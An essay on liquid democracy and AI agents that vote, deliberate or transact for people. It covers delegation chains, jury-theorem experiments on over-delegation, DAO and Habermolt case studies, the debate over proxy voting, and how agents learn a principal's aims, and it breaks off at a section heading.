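# Revocable proxy voting and its lessons for AI agents that act for citizens

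## How revocable proxy voting works and where AI delegates already act

Liquid democracy, also called revocable proxy voting, is a method of collective decision-making in which each member of a group either votes directly or delegates their vote to someone else, and can take it back at any time. It falls between direct and representative democracy. Direct democracy has everyone vote on everything, which takes more time and knowledge than most people can spare. In a representative democracy, people choose a representative and then wait, often for years, before they can choose another. Delegates in a liquid democracy have no terms of office and can lose most of their votes within a day.

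The *principal* is the person a *delegate* acts for. A delegate's *voting weight* is the number of votes it casts, including its own. In a *revocation*, the principal ends the delegation. Until recently, all delegates were people. Now software agents built on language models write opinions, vote in online organisations and shop on behalf of the people who set them up, so it has become a practical question how much of the experience with human delegates applies to them.

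### Five voters and a roof

Suppose the five members of a housing co-operative are voting on whether to replace the roof. Ana has no opinion about roofs and delegates to Ben. Ben delegates to Clara, a surveyor he trusts. The co-operative allows *transitive* delegation, meaning a delegate may pass on every vote received, so Ben's delegation carries Ana's vote along with his own. Clara now has a voting weight of three. She votes yes, and Dev and Eli, who have not delegated, vote no. The proposal is ahead three to two.

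Before the vote closes, Ana learns that the new roof would double her monthly charge. She revokes her delegation to Ben and votes no. Clara's weight drops to two, and the proposal fails, three to two. If Ben had revoked his delegation instead, he would have taken two votes from Clara, because Ana's delegation to him would still stand.

| Votes cast by | Ana | Ben | Clara | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
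| Chain intact | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana revokes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben revokes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A revocation in the middle of a chain can move many votes. Paulin (2020), in *Ten Years of Liquid Democracy Research*, gives a six-person case in which one member holds five votes until someone halfway down the chain redirects his delegation, after which two members hold three each. Swierczek (2012), in *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback*, treats this as the safeguard against powerful delegates, because anyone along the chain can break it. The safeguard works only if someone along the chain is paying attention.

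### What every system has to decide

The political theorists Blum and Zuber, whose definition Paulin quotes, require that members of a liquid democracy can vote directly on everything, delegate flexibly, pass on the votes they receive, and recall their own votes at any time. This definition leaves many design choices open.

A principal chooses the *scope* of a delegation, which may be a single issue, every issue in one subject area, or everything. Ana might give Ben her vote on buildings, give Dev her vote on finances, and keep her vote on pets. When delegations overlap, the natural rule is that the narrower one applies. Someone still has to decide whether the roof is a building question or a financial one, and that person has some power over the result.

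Delegation can be transitive or stop after a single step. Swierczek argues for transitivity because people often don't know who the expert is but do know someone who would. The drawback is that Ana chose Ben but her vote went to Clara, whom she may never have met. Under a single-step rule, Ben could not have passed her vote on, and if he hadn't cast it himself, the co-operative would have split two to two.

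Transitive chains can also form *cycles*. If Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Clara and Clara back to Ana, nobody casts their three votes, although none of them did anything unreasonable. The software can count all three as abstaining, or it can wait until one of them votes directly and let that person cast all three votes. It can also refuse the delegation that would close the loop, but Clara would then learn that Ana's vote was already reaching her, which is a problem if delegations are supposed to be private.

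Privacy is a harder problem in revocable proxy voting than in ordinary elections. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure and vote buying, but people can't judge a delegate whose votes they can't see. One compromise is to publish the votes of delegates who carry other people's votes and keep everyone else's secret. Some software, such as the Democracy Earth Foundation's Sovereign, offers both public and secret voting.

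Even "at any time" turns out to be a design choice. Civicracy, which researchers in Vienna developed in 2012 to fill councils by liquid delegation, deliberately slowed the movement of votes to prevent impulsive swings. And when Thomas von der Elbe compared early systems, he gave LiquidFeedback, the best-known of them, full marks for passing votes on but three out of ten for letting voters change their minds. (He gave full marks on both counts to Votorola, a project he himself worked on, so some caution is in order.)

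### From a Victorian pamphlet to working software

The idea is much older than the software. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884) that candidates be allowed to pass votes they had received to other candidates. This was transitive delegation, but voters could not revoke it. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock suggested that voters might either choose a representative or follow the debates on television and vote from home. Two years later James C. Miller worked out a similar programme, in which each citizen could vote on bills through a home terminal or name a proxy to do it.

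Nobody could build such a system at the time, because keeping constantly changing delegations up to date takes computers and a network. Michael Allan began work on Votorola in 2007, but Paulin found no documented use of it. Paulin's own system, Župa, followed in 2008 and 2009. A student union in Novo mesto, Slovenia, wrote Župa into its statute in 2010 but never committed to using it. The German Pirate Party did use LiquidFeedback, running its internal votes on it from May 2010 to May 2015.

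People seldom delegated their votes over the next ten years. From 2012 to 2015, Google ran an internal system for voting on matters like kitchen food and project logos. About 15,000 employees voted, and 3.6% of the votes were delegated. A regional election campaign in Lombardy opened a LiquidFeedback site in 2013 that drew 1,120 registrations, and three users reported using the delegation feature. By 2020, Paulin found adequate evidence for only six systems that combined transitive delegation with revocation, and only one case of sustained use, the Pirate Party.

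He also corrects several published claims. Demoex, a Swedish party that scholars have cited as an example of liquid democracy, only promised to vote as its members told it to. An online consultation for the German parliament got the label because an association called Liquid Democracy supplied the software, but the published accounts report no transitive delegation. Claims that an organisation has tried liquid democracy are worth checking for evidence that its members delegated votes.

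### AI delegates and their three jobs

An *AI delegate* is a software agent, built on a language model, that acts as a delegate. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful boundary: a person supplies the views, an agent acts on them while the person is absent, and the person can inspect and correct what the agent said. A chatbot that explains a ballot measure doesn't qualify, because the voter still does the voting. An AI mediator that drafts a common statement for a group doesn't qualify either when everyone in the group is present and reading. A simulated population on which researchers test a policy is also excluded, because the people it imitates can't correct it.

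AI delegates vote, deliberate (put a person's opinions into a discussion and respond to other people's), and negotiate or transact. These jobs differ in how easily a principal can repair a mistake. She can usually rewrite an opinion, and she can change a vote until the poll closes, but a purchase or an agreement involves another party, who may not want to undo it.

AI delegates deliberate for people on a small scale. On Habermolt, a public platform, agents interview their users, then write opinions and rank statements for them. Low and colleagues counted 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions there in May 2026.

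Voting by AI delegates has gone furthest in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. These are online bodies, often with large treasuries, whose token holders vote on proposals through software on a blockchain. The fullest trial was in the DAO of Arbitrum, a blockchain network. The DAO had lent seven million of its tokens to a project named Event Horizon so that ordinary users could share their voting power. Few users took part, and the project switched to AI agents. Each user told an agent what they cared about, and the agent read the proposals, voted, and reported back. The user could override any vote. Event Horizon reported over 120 agents within the first couple of weeks.

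It did not last. According to Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, the project had attracted 10 to 15 human voters per proposal against a target of 2,625. The agents brought that to 80 or 90 votes per proposal, and at the peak more than 200 agents were running. But the DAO had never agreed to the substitution. One delegate, writing in the forum thread *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, voted to wind the whole thing down because the shift to agents "was not part of the original mandate". The loan of tokens ran out around September 2025, and Shreves reports that the community declined to renew it. (Shreves writes on a personal blog, and other accounts of the ending are scarce.)

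Agents in the UOMI Network also vote for token holders, under rules fixed in advance, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026). But there are fewer such agents than the marketing suggests. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 855 projects that combine blockchains with AI. It found 91 whose descriptions mention governance, voting, proposals or a DAO, and only ten that describe an agent as a participant in governance. More often the project sells an agent, and people who buy its token get a vote.

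Muse, a personal agent that Meta presented in September 2026, does the third job. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), which drew on a call with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. About a quarter of the people who create a Muse use it every day, according to the Ukrainian-language report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Users connect it to their email and calendars, and some let it buy things.

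OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, became available to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user has already bought, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that subscribers in the United States can also approve purchases through a wallet in the app, and that the agents will soon have their own email addresses.

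An agent that can read someone's email, write in their name and spend their money already has most of the abilities it would need to answer a public consultation or negotiate with a council office, though neither company markets its agent as a political delegate.

In public elections, by contrast, AI delegates are only a proposal. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, introduces the idea of authorising software to cast a citizen's vote with the words "far more speculatively". In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on every bill, with its owner deciding how much freedom it gets. Lavi concedes that the plan is close to paradoxical, because the leaders who would have to set it up would lose power as a result.

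### How much carries over from human delegates

Human delegates have jobs, get tired and lose interest, and when they stop turning up, a principal may eventually notice. An AI delegate keeps going regardless, so its continued activity is no evidence of a continuing relationship with the user. Event Horizon designed its agents to represent a user "until told otherwise", which could well mean long after the user has forgotten that the agent exists.

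Human delegates are also scarce, which is largely why votes pile up on a few of them. A housing co-operative, for example, may have only a few surveyors. Software is cheap enough for each principal to have a separate delegate with a weight of one, so the pile-up seems to disappear.

I would be too quick, though, to conclude that power has spread out, because a million separate delegates may all run on one model.

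Event Horizon argued that a thousand agents representing a thousand people with 95% accuracy are clearly better than ten people representing themselves perfectly. The 95% is an assumption, and even if it is correct, it could mean fifty wrong votes on every proposal, which would partly cancel out, or a thousand wrong votes on one proposal in twenty. Human delegates who make up their own minds tend to make scattered errors, but copies of one model may all be wrong on the same proposal.

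When Ana delegates to an agent instead of to Ben, she also depends on the company that built the agent, runs it and can change it overnight. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that this is where the comparison with human agents breaks down. The company may have its own interests. Сизов reports that Meta intends to keep Muse free for most users and take a percentage of the commerce that passes through it. The company may also have a good deal of access. Event Horizon could read every conversation between users and their agents, and reserved the right to freeze agents that looked suspicious. No human proxy comes with a third party who can do that, though Event Horizon had a decent reason, since someone had been using fake accounts to capture the pool.

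The principal, however, is a person in both cases. Findings about whether people read what their delegates do, or remember to revoke, should therefore apply fairly well to AI delegates. If anything, failing to check or revoke is a bigger problem when the delegate acts more often. Findings about how delegates behave, or how votes gather on popular ones, need fresh evidence from AI delegates.

### Nominal and real control

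Ana's revocation worked in the example because she found out about the monthly charge, she did so before the vote closed, and her revocation changed the count. If any one of these had been missing, the roof would have gone ahead even though she had the right to revoke.

An act by a delegate is *misrepresentation* if the principal, properly informed, would reject it. Principals have *real control* if they notice misrepresentation, they can respond in time, and their response takes effect. They have *nominal control* if they have a right to correct or revoke but could not or would not use it when misrepresented. Real control requires all three conditions, so their rates multiply. If half of the principals notice a given misrepresentation, half of those respond in time, and 90% of their revocations take effect, then 22.5% of the people misrepresented get it corrected (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225),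 though all of them had the right to revoke.

The same definition explains why a low rate of revocation tells an observer so little. Satisfied principals don't revoke, and neither do principals who have no idea what is going on. Event Horizon nevertheless proposed to infer satisfaction partly from continued use: a user who lets the agent go on voting is presumably content. (It also planned to ask users after votes, which is a better idea.)

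Its design shows how the other two conditions can also fail. The project advertised that agents could compress the whole voting process into minutes, which would leave a principal little time to object. It also routed all voting through the agents, so a user who wanted to vote manually had to ask the agent to cast that vote, and the override depended on the same software it was meant to override.

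## Deciding when to delegate and when to vote or abstain

Delegation moves votes to better-informed people, but it also discards whatever the people who delegate know. Clara the surveyor knows more about roofs than Ben does, so the co-operative ought to decide better on that account when she casts his vote. Ben, though, may have a damp patch on his ceiling that Clara has never seen. If he delegates, the decision is made without that information, and Clara's opinion counts twice. Whether the group gains depends on whether the added expertise outweighs the lost information.

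### What a crowd of mediocre judges can do

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how useful even small amounts of information can be when many voters combine them. His *jury theorem* concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, somewhat above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

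If each voter is right 60% of the time, a group of five is right 68% of the time and a group of 101 about 98% of the time. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) concludes that a large enough crowd of such voters is right more often than any small committee, unless someone on the committee is infallible. The theorem also implies that a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong if each voter is right slightly less than half the time.

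So a group may lose a lot by delegating all its votes to its best member, but it could still gain by delegating a few.

### Five voters, one of them an expert

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, worked out how many members should delegate. In their model, everyone wants the correct answer and members can't talk to each other before voting. Everyone knows which members are experts and how often the experts are right. The non-experts each know their own accuracy, which is between a coin toss and the experts' level, but they don't know each other's. Members can vote or delegate, and each delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert. Under a rival rule, members can vote or abstain.

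Take a group of five with one expert, who is right 70% of the time. The other four have accuracies anywhere from 50% to 70%, averaging 60%. If all five vote, the group gets the right answer when the expert is right and at least two of the others agree, or when she is wrong and at least three of the others are right. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.821 + 0.3 × 0.475 = 0.717. If all four delegate to the expert, she decides alone and the probability drops to 0.700.

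The group does best when only members with an accuracy below 54.3% delegate, and it is then right with probability 0.731. Someone who is right 51% of the time adds almost nothing by voting, and the expert can make better use of the vote. But the expert needs only two extra votes to hold a majority, after which the remaining voters cannot change the result.

| Chance that each non-expert delegates | Chance that the expert holds a majority | Chance that the group is right |
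|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.717 |
| 21.5% | 20% | 0.731 |
| 43% | 58% | 0.723 |
| 75% | 95% | 0.704 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.700 |

Mooers and colleagues give the group's chances of deciding correctly at delegation rates of 0%, 21.5% and 100%. The other figures are calculated from the same assumptions, with the least accurate members delegating first. On these assumptions, delegation starts to do harm once slightly more than half of the non-experts delegate.

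Their theorem generalises the example. In any finite group with at least two non-experts, whose accuracies can fall anywhere between one half and the experts' level, there is an equilibrium with some delegation that gives better results than everyone voting. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no member could improve the result by changing only their own choice.) The proof starts from the fact that when everyone wants the same thing, the best possible pattern must be an equilibrium, since otherwise some member could improve on it. Everyone voting is not an equilibrium, because a member who is barely better than a coin toss would improve the result by delegating. The best pattern must therefore include some delegation.

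Abstention has no such guarantee, because in some groups with an odd number of members, having everyone vote beats every equilibrium in which people abstain. Neither delegation nor abstention always beats the other. In the group of five, the best pattern of abstention gives 0.724, a little worse than the best delegation. In a group of fifteen with three experts, having everyone vote gives 0.832, the best delegation 0.843 and the best pattern of abstention 0.849.

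These gains are small, and a group can easily miss them. The theorem shows that a good pattern of delegation exists, but not that people will find it. In the group of fifteen, the largest possible loss from delegation is over six times the largest possible gain.

### What people did when they had the choice

Mooers and colleagues tried the game on 300 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, who played over Zoom. In each round a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Every player received a message naming a colour and the probability that the message was accurate. Groups had five members and one expert, or fifteen members and three experts. Experts had to vote. The others could delegate in some rounds and abstain in others. Half the players played a second version, in which anyone who delegated or abstained also had to say how they would have voted.

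Players delegated far too much. The best delegation rate was 21.5% in groups of five and 16.2% in groups of fifteen, but the actual rates were two to three and a half times as high. Abstention rates were close to the best rate of about 40%. The contrast was sharpest among players who were nearly as accurate as the experts, at 65% or more. In groups of five, these players delegated more than 37% of the time but abstained only 9% of the time.

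The researchers favour the explanation that people compare themselves only with the expert and forget the other voters. A player who is right 55% of the time delegates to an expert who is right 70% of the time, which would be correct if they were the only two voters. But the other players make the same comparison, and their combined delegations let the expert decide the outcome alone. On this explanation, people who consider abstaining think instead about who will be left to vote. This is still a conjecture. Players learned after each round how many others had delegated, and it hardly affected what they did next.

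Delegation did worse than voting by all in three of four comparisons (two group sizes in each of two versions), and abstention did as well or slightly better in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is not very surprising because the rules usually produce the same decision. Delegation and voting by all agreed more than 70% of the time, so there were few decisions on which one could do better than the other.

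The researchers resampled the data by drawing players at random, each with a full record of choices, putting them into new groups and replaying the whole experiment 100,000 times. They compared each pair of rules only on decisions where the two gave different results. Voting by all was right more often than delegation in 70% of the replays with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of fifteen. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively.

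These percentages are shares of replayed experiments, and the gap in actual decisions is much smaller. The two rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. In groups of five, the most common outcome was that delegation got 46% of these right and voting by all got 54%, so the overall difference is around two percentage points. Resampling also adds no new people, so it shows only which rule the existing players' choices favor. In groups of five, how strongly they favored voting by all depended on the version, with voting by all beating delegation in 85% of replays of the first version and only 55% of the second.

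### The moving dots

The numbers on the screen may have caused the trouble, since few people outside a laboratory know that they are right 55% of the time. So Mooers and colleagues ran a second experiment with 550 people online, in groups of 5, 15 and 125. Each person saw 300 dots for one second. Either 5% or 3% of the dots moved together while the rest moved at random, and the person had to say whether the dots moving together were going left or right. Half of the participants could then choose to vote or delegate, and the other half could choose to vote or abstain. The experts were people who had scored in the top fifth of their group over the previous forty tasks.

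People again delegated more than they abstained, by about 22 percentage points. Voting by all produced the most correct decisions at every group size. In the replays, it beat delegation 87% of the time in groups of 5, 97% in groups of 15 and 95% in the group of 125. There was only one group of 125 for each rule, so that last figure depends heavily on who was in it. Abstention was close to a draw with voting by all, which came out ahead in 58%, 69% and 48% of replays at the same group sizes.

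Participants judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. On the easier version of the task, they thought experts were right 71% of the time. Experts were actually right 63% of the time, and everyone else 58%. Participants overrated them partly because a top score over forty tasks includes some luck, which doesn't carry over to the next task. Anyone who picks a delegate based on a short run of good calls will overrate that delegate for the same reason.

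Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that people delegate too readily when a labelled expert is available. The evidence on how much harm this does is weaker, but the harm seems slight in small groups.

### The impossibility result and the replies to it

In 2018, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proved that a large class of delegation rules can't be both safe and useful. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) describes this result and then responds to it.

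Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia model voters in a social network who can delegate only to people they know. They generously assume that voters delegate only to someone more accurate than themselves. A delegation rule is *local* if each voter's decision depends only on that voter's neighbourhood. It does *no harm* if, in large enough groups, delegation is never more than negligibly worse than everyone voting directly. It has *positive gain* if delegation is strictly better in at least some cases. They prove that no local rule meets both requirements on every network.

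A group can become much less accurate even when every member delegates to someone more accurate than themselves. Suppose a thousand people are each independently right 60% of the time, and all of them know one person who is right 70% of the time. If they all vote, the majority is almost certain to be right. If they all delegate to that person, the group is right only 70% of the time. This happens because no one can see how many others are making the same choice.

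Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia also found that capping the number of votes any delegate can receive avoids the problem. The cap has to grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters. For a million voters that square root is less than four, but the proof concerns how fast the cap may grow as the group does, so it doesn't imply that the cap should be four. Halpern and colleagues object that enforcing a cap would require a central planner to monitor and control delegations.

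They prefer to change the model so that anyone can delegate to anyone, arguing that people have often heard of experts they don't know. They prove that three patterns of delegation satisfy both requirements with high probability in large groups. In the first, each voter has a fixed chance of delegating and picks at random among people more accurate than themselves. In the second, voters can delegate to anyone but favour more accurate people. In the third, less accurate voters are more likely to delegate, and they choose their delegate at random from the whole group.

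Picking delegates at random can help because the less accurate voters drop out, so those still voting are more accurate on average, and because the delegated votes are spread too widely for anyone to gather many. Abstention works in nearly the same way.

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) extended this theory and tested it in six experiments with 168 participants. Members of each group knew each other and answered general-knowledge questions, either themselves or through a delegate of their choice. Mooers and colleagues describe the results as encouraging on two points: votes tended to move from less to more accurate people, and they did not concentrate too heavily on a few people. But delegation did not produce significantly more correct answers than having everyone vote. Even this study, the most favorable to delegation, therefore offers little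 evidence that groups decide better with it.

The results differ mainly because delegated votes go to different places. In Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia's bad networks, everyone knows the same few people. Mooers and colleagues get a similar concentration of votes by labelling a fifth of the group as experts and sending them every delegated vote. Halpern and colleagues spread delegations across the whole population. They also fix people's willingness to delegate in advance, whereas people in the laboratory chose for themselves and delegated too much. Their model also allows for voters who are wrong more often than right, whom a group is better off without. Delegated votes in a real organisation could be concentrated or spread out, depending on whether its software shows every newcomer the same list of popular delegates. A later section covers how concentrated votes became in actual systems.

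Choosing delegates before all the information is in adds a further complication. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies delegations that people make before a public event, such as an audit report, which may be accurate or misleading. Suppose ordinary voters are right 60% of the time whatever the report contains, while a hundred or so auditors are each right 90% of the time if the report is accurate and 40% if it is misleading. If both cases are equally likely, the auditors average 65% and look like the better choice. But if everyone delegates to them, a misleading report makes most of them wrong together, and the group's overall chance of being right falls from near certainty to about 50%. The paper's most cautious remedy is to delegate only to someone who would be better in either case.

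### When the delegate knows more than any voter

In the five-voter example, the expert was only slightly better than her neighbours. An AI delegate that has read every surveyor's manual could be much better. Mooers and colleagues tried a case where the expert is right 90% of the time and the others still average 60%. The gain over having everyone vote rises to 14%, and it is practically the same whether the others delegate or abstain. With an expert that good, most members of a small group should do one or the other.

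In a large group, the answer depends on how independent the voters are. By Condorcet's arithmetic, about 40 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time match a delegate who is right 90% of the time, and about 130 match one who is right 99% of the time. If this described a real electorate, a city would have nothing to learn from any AI. It doesn't, of course. People read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes, so a million voters may contain far fewer than a million independent judgements. A well-informed AI could be worth a great deal to them. (If each of them has an AI delegate and all the delegates make the same mistakes, the problem returns in a new form.)

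But an AI can tell people what it knows without holding any votes. Ana can ask it whether the roof will last ten years and then cast her own vote. She gets most of the benefit of its knowledge and can still reject its advice.

More importantly, all of these calculations assume that there is a correct answer and that everybody wants it. Strnad lists this among the strong assumptions behind his analysis and notes that philosophers dispute whether political and moral questions have correct answers at all. He suggests that for an organisation that exists to make money, the right decision is arguably the one that maximises the market price of its tokens. A housing co-operative has no such measure. A delegate can be right or wrong about how long the roof will last, but whether Ana should pay double so that the top floor stays dry is not a question of fact, so it makes no sense to call a delegate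 70% accurate about it.

Mooers and colleagues also consider differing values, using a small example with one expert and two other voters. Each of the two has an even chance of wanting the opposite of what the expert wants. If both simply delegate to her, each gets the outcome they prefer exactly half the time, however much she knows, because her knowledge helps a voter who shares her aims as much as it harms one who doesn't.

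The same reasoning applies to an AI delegate that understands its principal imperfectly. Suppose it has her aims right with probability *a* and the facts right with probability *p*, and that a mistake about either one reverses its vote. Two mistakes cancel out, so it votes as she would want with probability *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). With *a* at 80% and *p* at 90%, that is 74%. Raising *p* to 99% increases it to 79%, while raising *a* to 90% instead increases it to 82%. So once a delegate is well informed, learning more about what its principal wants usually improves its votes more than learning more facts.

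Delegation makes most sense when the question is largely factual, the group is small, the delegate is much better informed and shares the voter's aims, and few others have chosen the same delegate. Someone who knows even a little that others don't should usually vote, while a person who knows nothing and has no preference about the outcome can abstain, which gives more weight to everyone who votes. Strnad favours *partial abstention*, which lets people match the weight of their vote to their confidence, for example by casting only sixty of the hundred votes they hold. In his tests it compares well with delegation.

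But none of these models include what a voter loses by abstaining. A tenant who abstains because she doesn't understand the accounts also gives up her say on who pays.

### Should citizens delegate political judgement at all?

Some people think that citizens shouldn't hand their political judgement to software, even if delegation leads to better decisions.

Lavi wants every citizen to have an AI agent that votes on legislation. She points out that people already delegate almost everything to elected representatives, who have to guess what their voters think about most bills. She compares the agent to a lawyer. Its job is to serve its owner's interests with expertise and superhuman reading speed, so it needn't be a copy of its owner. On this view, delegating to it gives people more political agency than they have now.

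Lavi also considers the objection that a public with direct control over legislation could be manipulated, or could vote on a whim because no one has to answer for the result. She replies that constitutions already protect some principles from swings of opinion and that her system would need similar protections, with separate procedures for different kinds of law. The agents could be manipulated too, since they would get their information largely from digital media. She addresses this less fully, suggesting that citizens might choose which sources their agents rely on.

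On privacy, she argues that armies and banks manage to operate digitally, that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and that the need for it may disappear once power is widely distributed. The last point assumes the system has already succeeded, and voters can face pressure from employers and relatives as well as from governments.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more cautious about a similar future in a book that AI Frontiers excerpted. They expect AI to begin by advising voters on ballot questions and imagine that it might later act as their proxy. Ballots could then have hundreds of items, each with more than two options, because nobody would have to read them all. The proxy would vote on its own when its owner's record made the answer clear, and otherwise ask the owner. If everyone had equal access to a proxy, people who now vote less often, such as poorer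 citizens, could have a more equal say. They also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations, none of whom could correct what a proxy said for them.

Their main worry is that people would lose the ability to govern themselves. They can accept people forgetting how to drive once cars drive themselves, but not this loss. People form political preferences by learning, discussing and arguing, they argue, so software can't simply find those preferences ready-made, and "the act of doing democracy makes democracy work". A person who lets a proxy do the arguing may end up believing the proxy's account of what she thinks.

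Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, build their programme on this concern. They want AI to help people deliberate "without substituting machine judgment for human choice", and they contrast this with liquid democracy. They cite evidence that people who take part in organised deliberation learn about the issue, become more moderate and feel less hostile to opponents. A delegate can't have these experiences on someone's behalf. Organised deliberation has been hard to scale, and a citizens' assembly typically has only 50 to 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues think language models can remove much of the cost by prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and moderating the discussion.

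Lavi's reply to this kind of proposal is that platforms for finding agreement, such as Polis, still need people to read and write statements, so they run into the same shortage of time that made direct democracy impractical. This seems right to me as far as it goes. AI can replace the paid facilitator, but participants still have to give up their evening. Enríquez and colleagues insist that participants spend this time, because they think people would lose the benefit if they weighed other views and changed their minds any faster.

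AI can affect the result even in a supporting role. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views. Just as a delegate can misunderstand Ana and misrepresent her, a summary can leave out her opinion and hide it from everyone in the discussion, and she may never find out.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Evidence for the benefits of deliberation comes from people who turned up, often with trained facilitators and payment, so it is a poor guide to people who never would. The fear that proxies will make citizens forget how to judge for themselves is plausible, but it is still a prediction. The most important consideration is what the person would otherwise have done. If Ana would have gone to the meeting and argued about the roof, she and her neighbours lose something when an agent goes in her place. But if she would have ignored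 the matter, as nearly all of Event Horizon's intended human voters did, the agent doesn't replace any deliberation.

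## Telling an AI delegate what a person wants and checking that it has understood

An agent that goes to the meeting in Ana's place has to know what she would have argued for. Once it has most of the facts right, understanding her aims helps it more than learning further facts, so how it learns her aims matters a lot. She can write rules for it, fill in a questionnaire, hand over her past votes or sit for an interview. A company can also train a model on the choices that she and other people have made.

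### Rules, questionnaires and past votes

A fixed rule, like those the UOMI agents follow, is the simplest instruction. Ana might tell her agent to vote against anything that raises her monthly charge by more than 5%. She can predict what it will do, and anyone can check afterwards whether it followed the rule. But a rule accounts only for what she thought of when she wrote it. If the roof starts leaking into her bedroom, the agent will still vote against a repair that raises her charge by more than 5%. If she has also told it to support urgent repairs, the two rules conflict, and neither specifies which matters more to her.

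A questionnaire covers more topics with less effort. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 Germans who had answered a survey after the 2025 election, and asked it to recommend a party to each person. Its recommendation matched an expert model's for just under 70% of them. For a slim majority, the recommended party was closer to the person's stated preferences than the party they had supported. The AI may have corrected these people's mistakes, or they may have chosen for reasons the questionnaire didn't cover, such as trust in a party's leader.

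Past votes show what someone did when she had to choose, including on trade-offs that questionnaires seldom cover. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI delegates for shareholders, cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues in which models given earlier votes on policy statements predicted votes on new statements accurately and estimated their own uncertainty realistically. But votes don't record reasons. If Ana voted against a new boiler because she distrusted the contractor, an agent might conclude that she opposes spending. People who rarely vote might therefore want a delegate most, but they also have the fewest past votes to give it.

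Giving a model a person's past answers seems to work better than giving it a description of the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built models of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. When given all the available information about a person, all three language models they tried made more accurate predictions from the raw record of past answers than from a written character sketch. More answers helped, but the gains shrank once a model had the most informative three quarters of the questions.

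### An interview kept as memory

An interview can bring out the reasons that votes and questionnaires miss. Habermolt, the platform where agents deliberate for their users, relies on an interview.

A user creates an agent on the platform or connects one that runs elsewhere. The agent interviews the user and writes what it judges worth keeping into a *memory*, a free-text document that it uses in every debate. The user sets how often the agent runs. On each run, it looks through the open debates and joins a debate if it judges that its memory is sufficient. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements that agents have proposed as the group's common position, and may propose one itself. The platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, and displays the winner.

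The user doesn't have to be present for any of this, or even know about it. She can also send the agent to a particular debate, and it will first interview her on that topic and update its memory. She can edit the memory, the opinions and the rankings at any time, though very few users have corrected an opinion.

The agent can go wrong as early as the interview. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an account by Habermolt's founders, gives the example of a debate on banning social media for people under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also chooses what to write down and how to interpret a vague answer.

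Habermolt also fills gaps in users' rankings with guesses. When someone's agent proposes a new statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until each agent next adjusts its own. Until then, a user has an official position on a statement that neither she nor her agent has considered.

Low and colleagues looked for signs of misrepresentation by measuring how similar the opinions in each debate were. They used cosine similarity, which compares texts after software has converted them into lists of numbers. Higher scores mean more similar texts, up to a maximum of 1. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745. Agents running outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote 107 opinions that averaged 0.747. The 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one debate,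 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a reasonable amount in memory.

Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). This may be because the model falls back on its usual view of a topic when the memory, however long, contains nothing relevant.

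Similarity between agents' opinions is still only indirect evidence of misrepresentation, because people who agree should have similar opinions. The measure also picks up wording, so two opinions that disagree can look similar if they share a stock opening. The users who sat through an interview on a topic may have cared more about it and had more unusual views to begin with, and 33 opinions is a small sample. A distinctive opinion can also misstate the user's view. To find out whether an agent misrepresents its user, someone has to compare what it wrote with what the user thinks.

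### Training a model on people's choices

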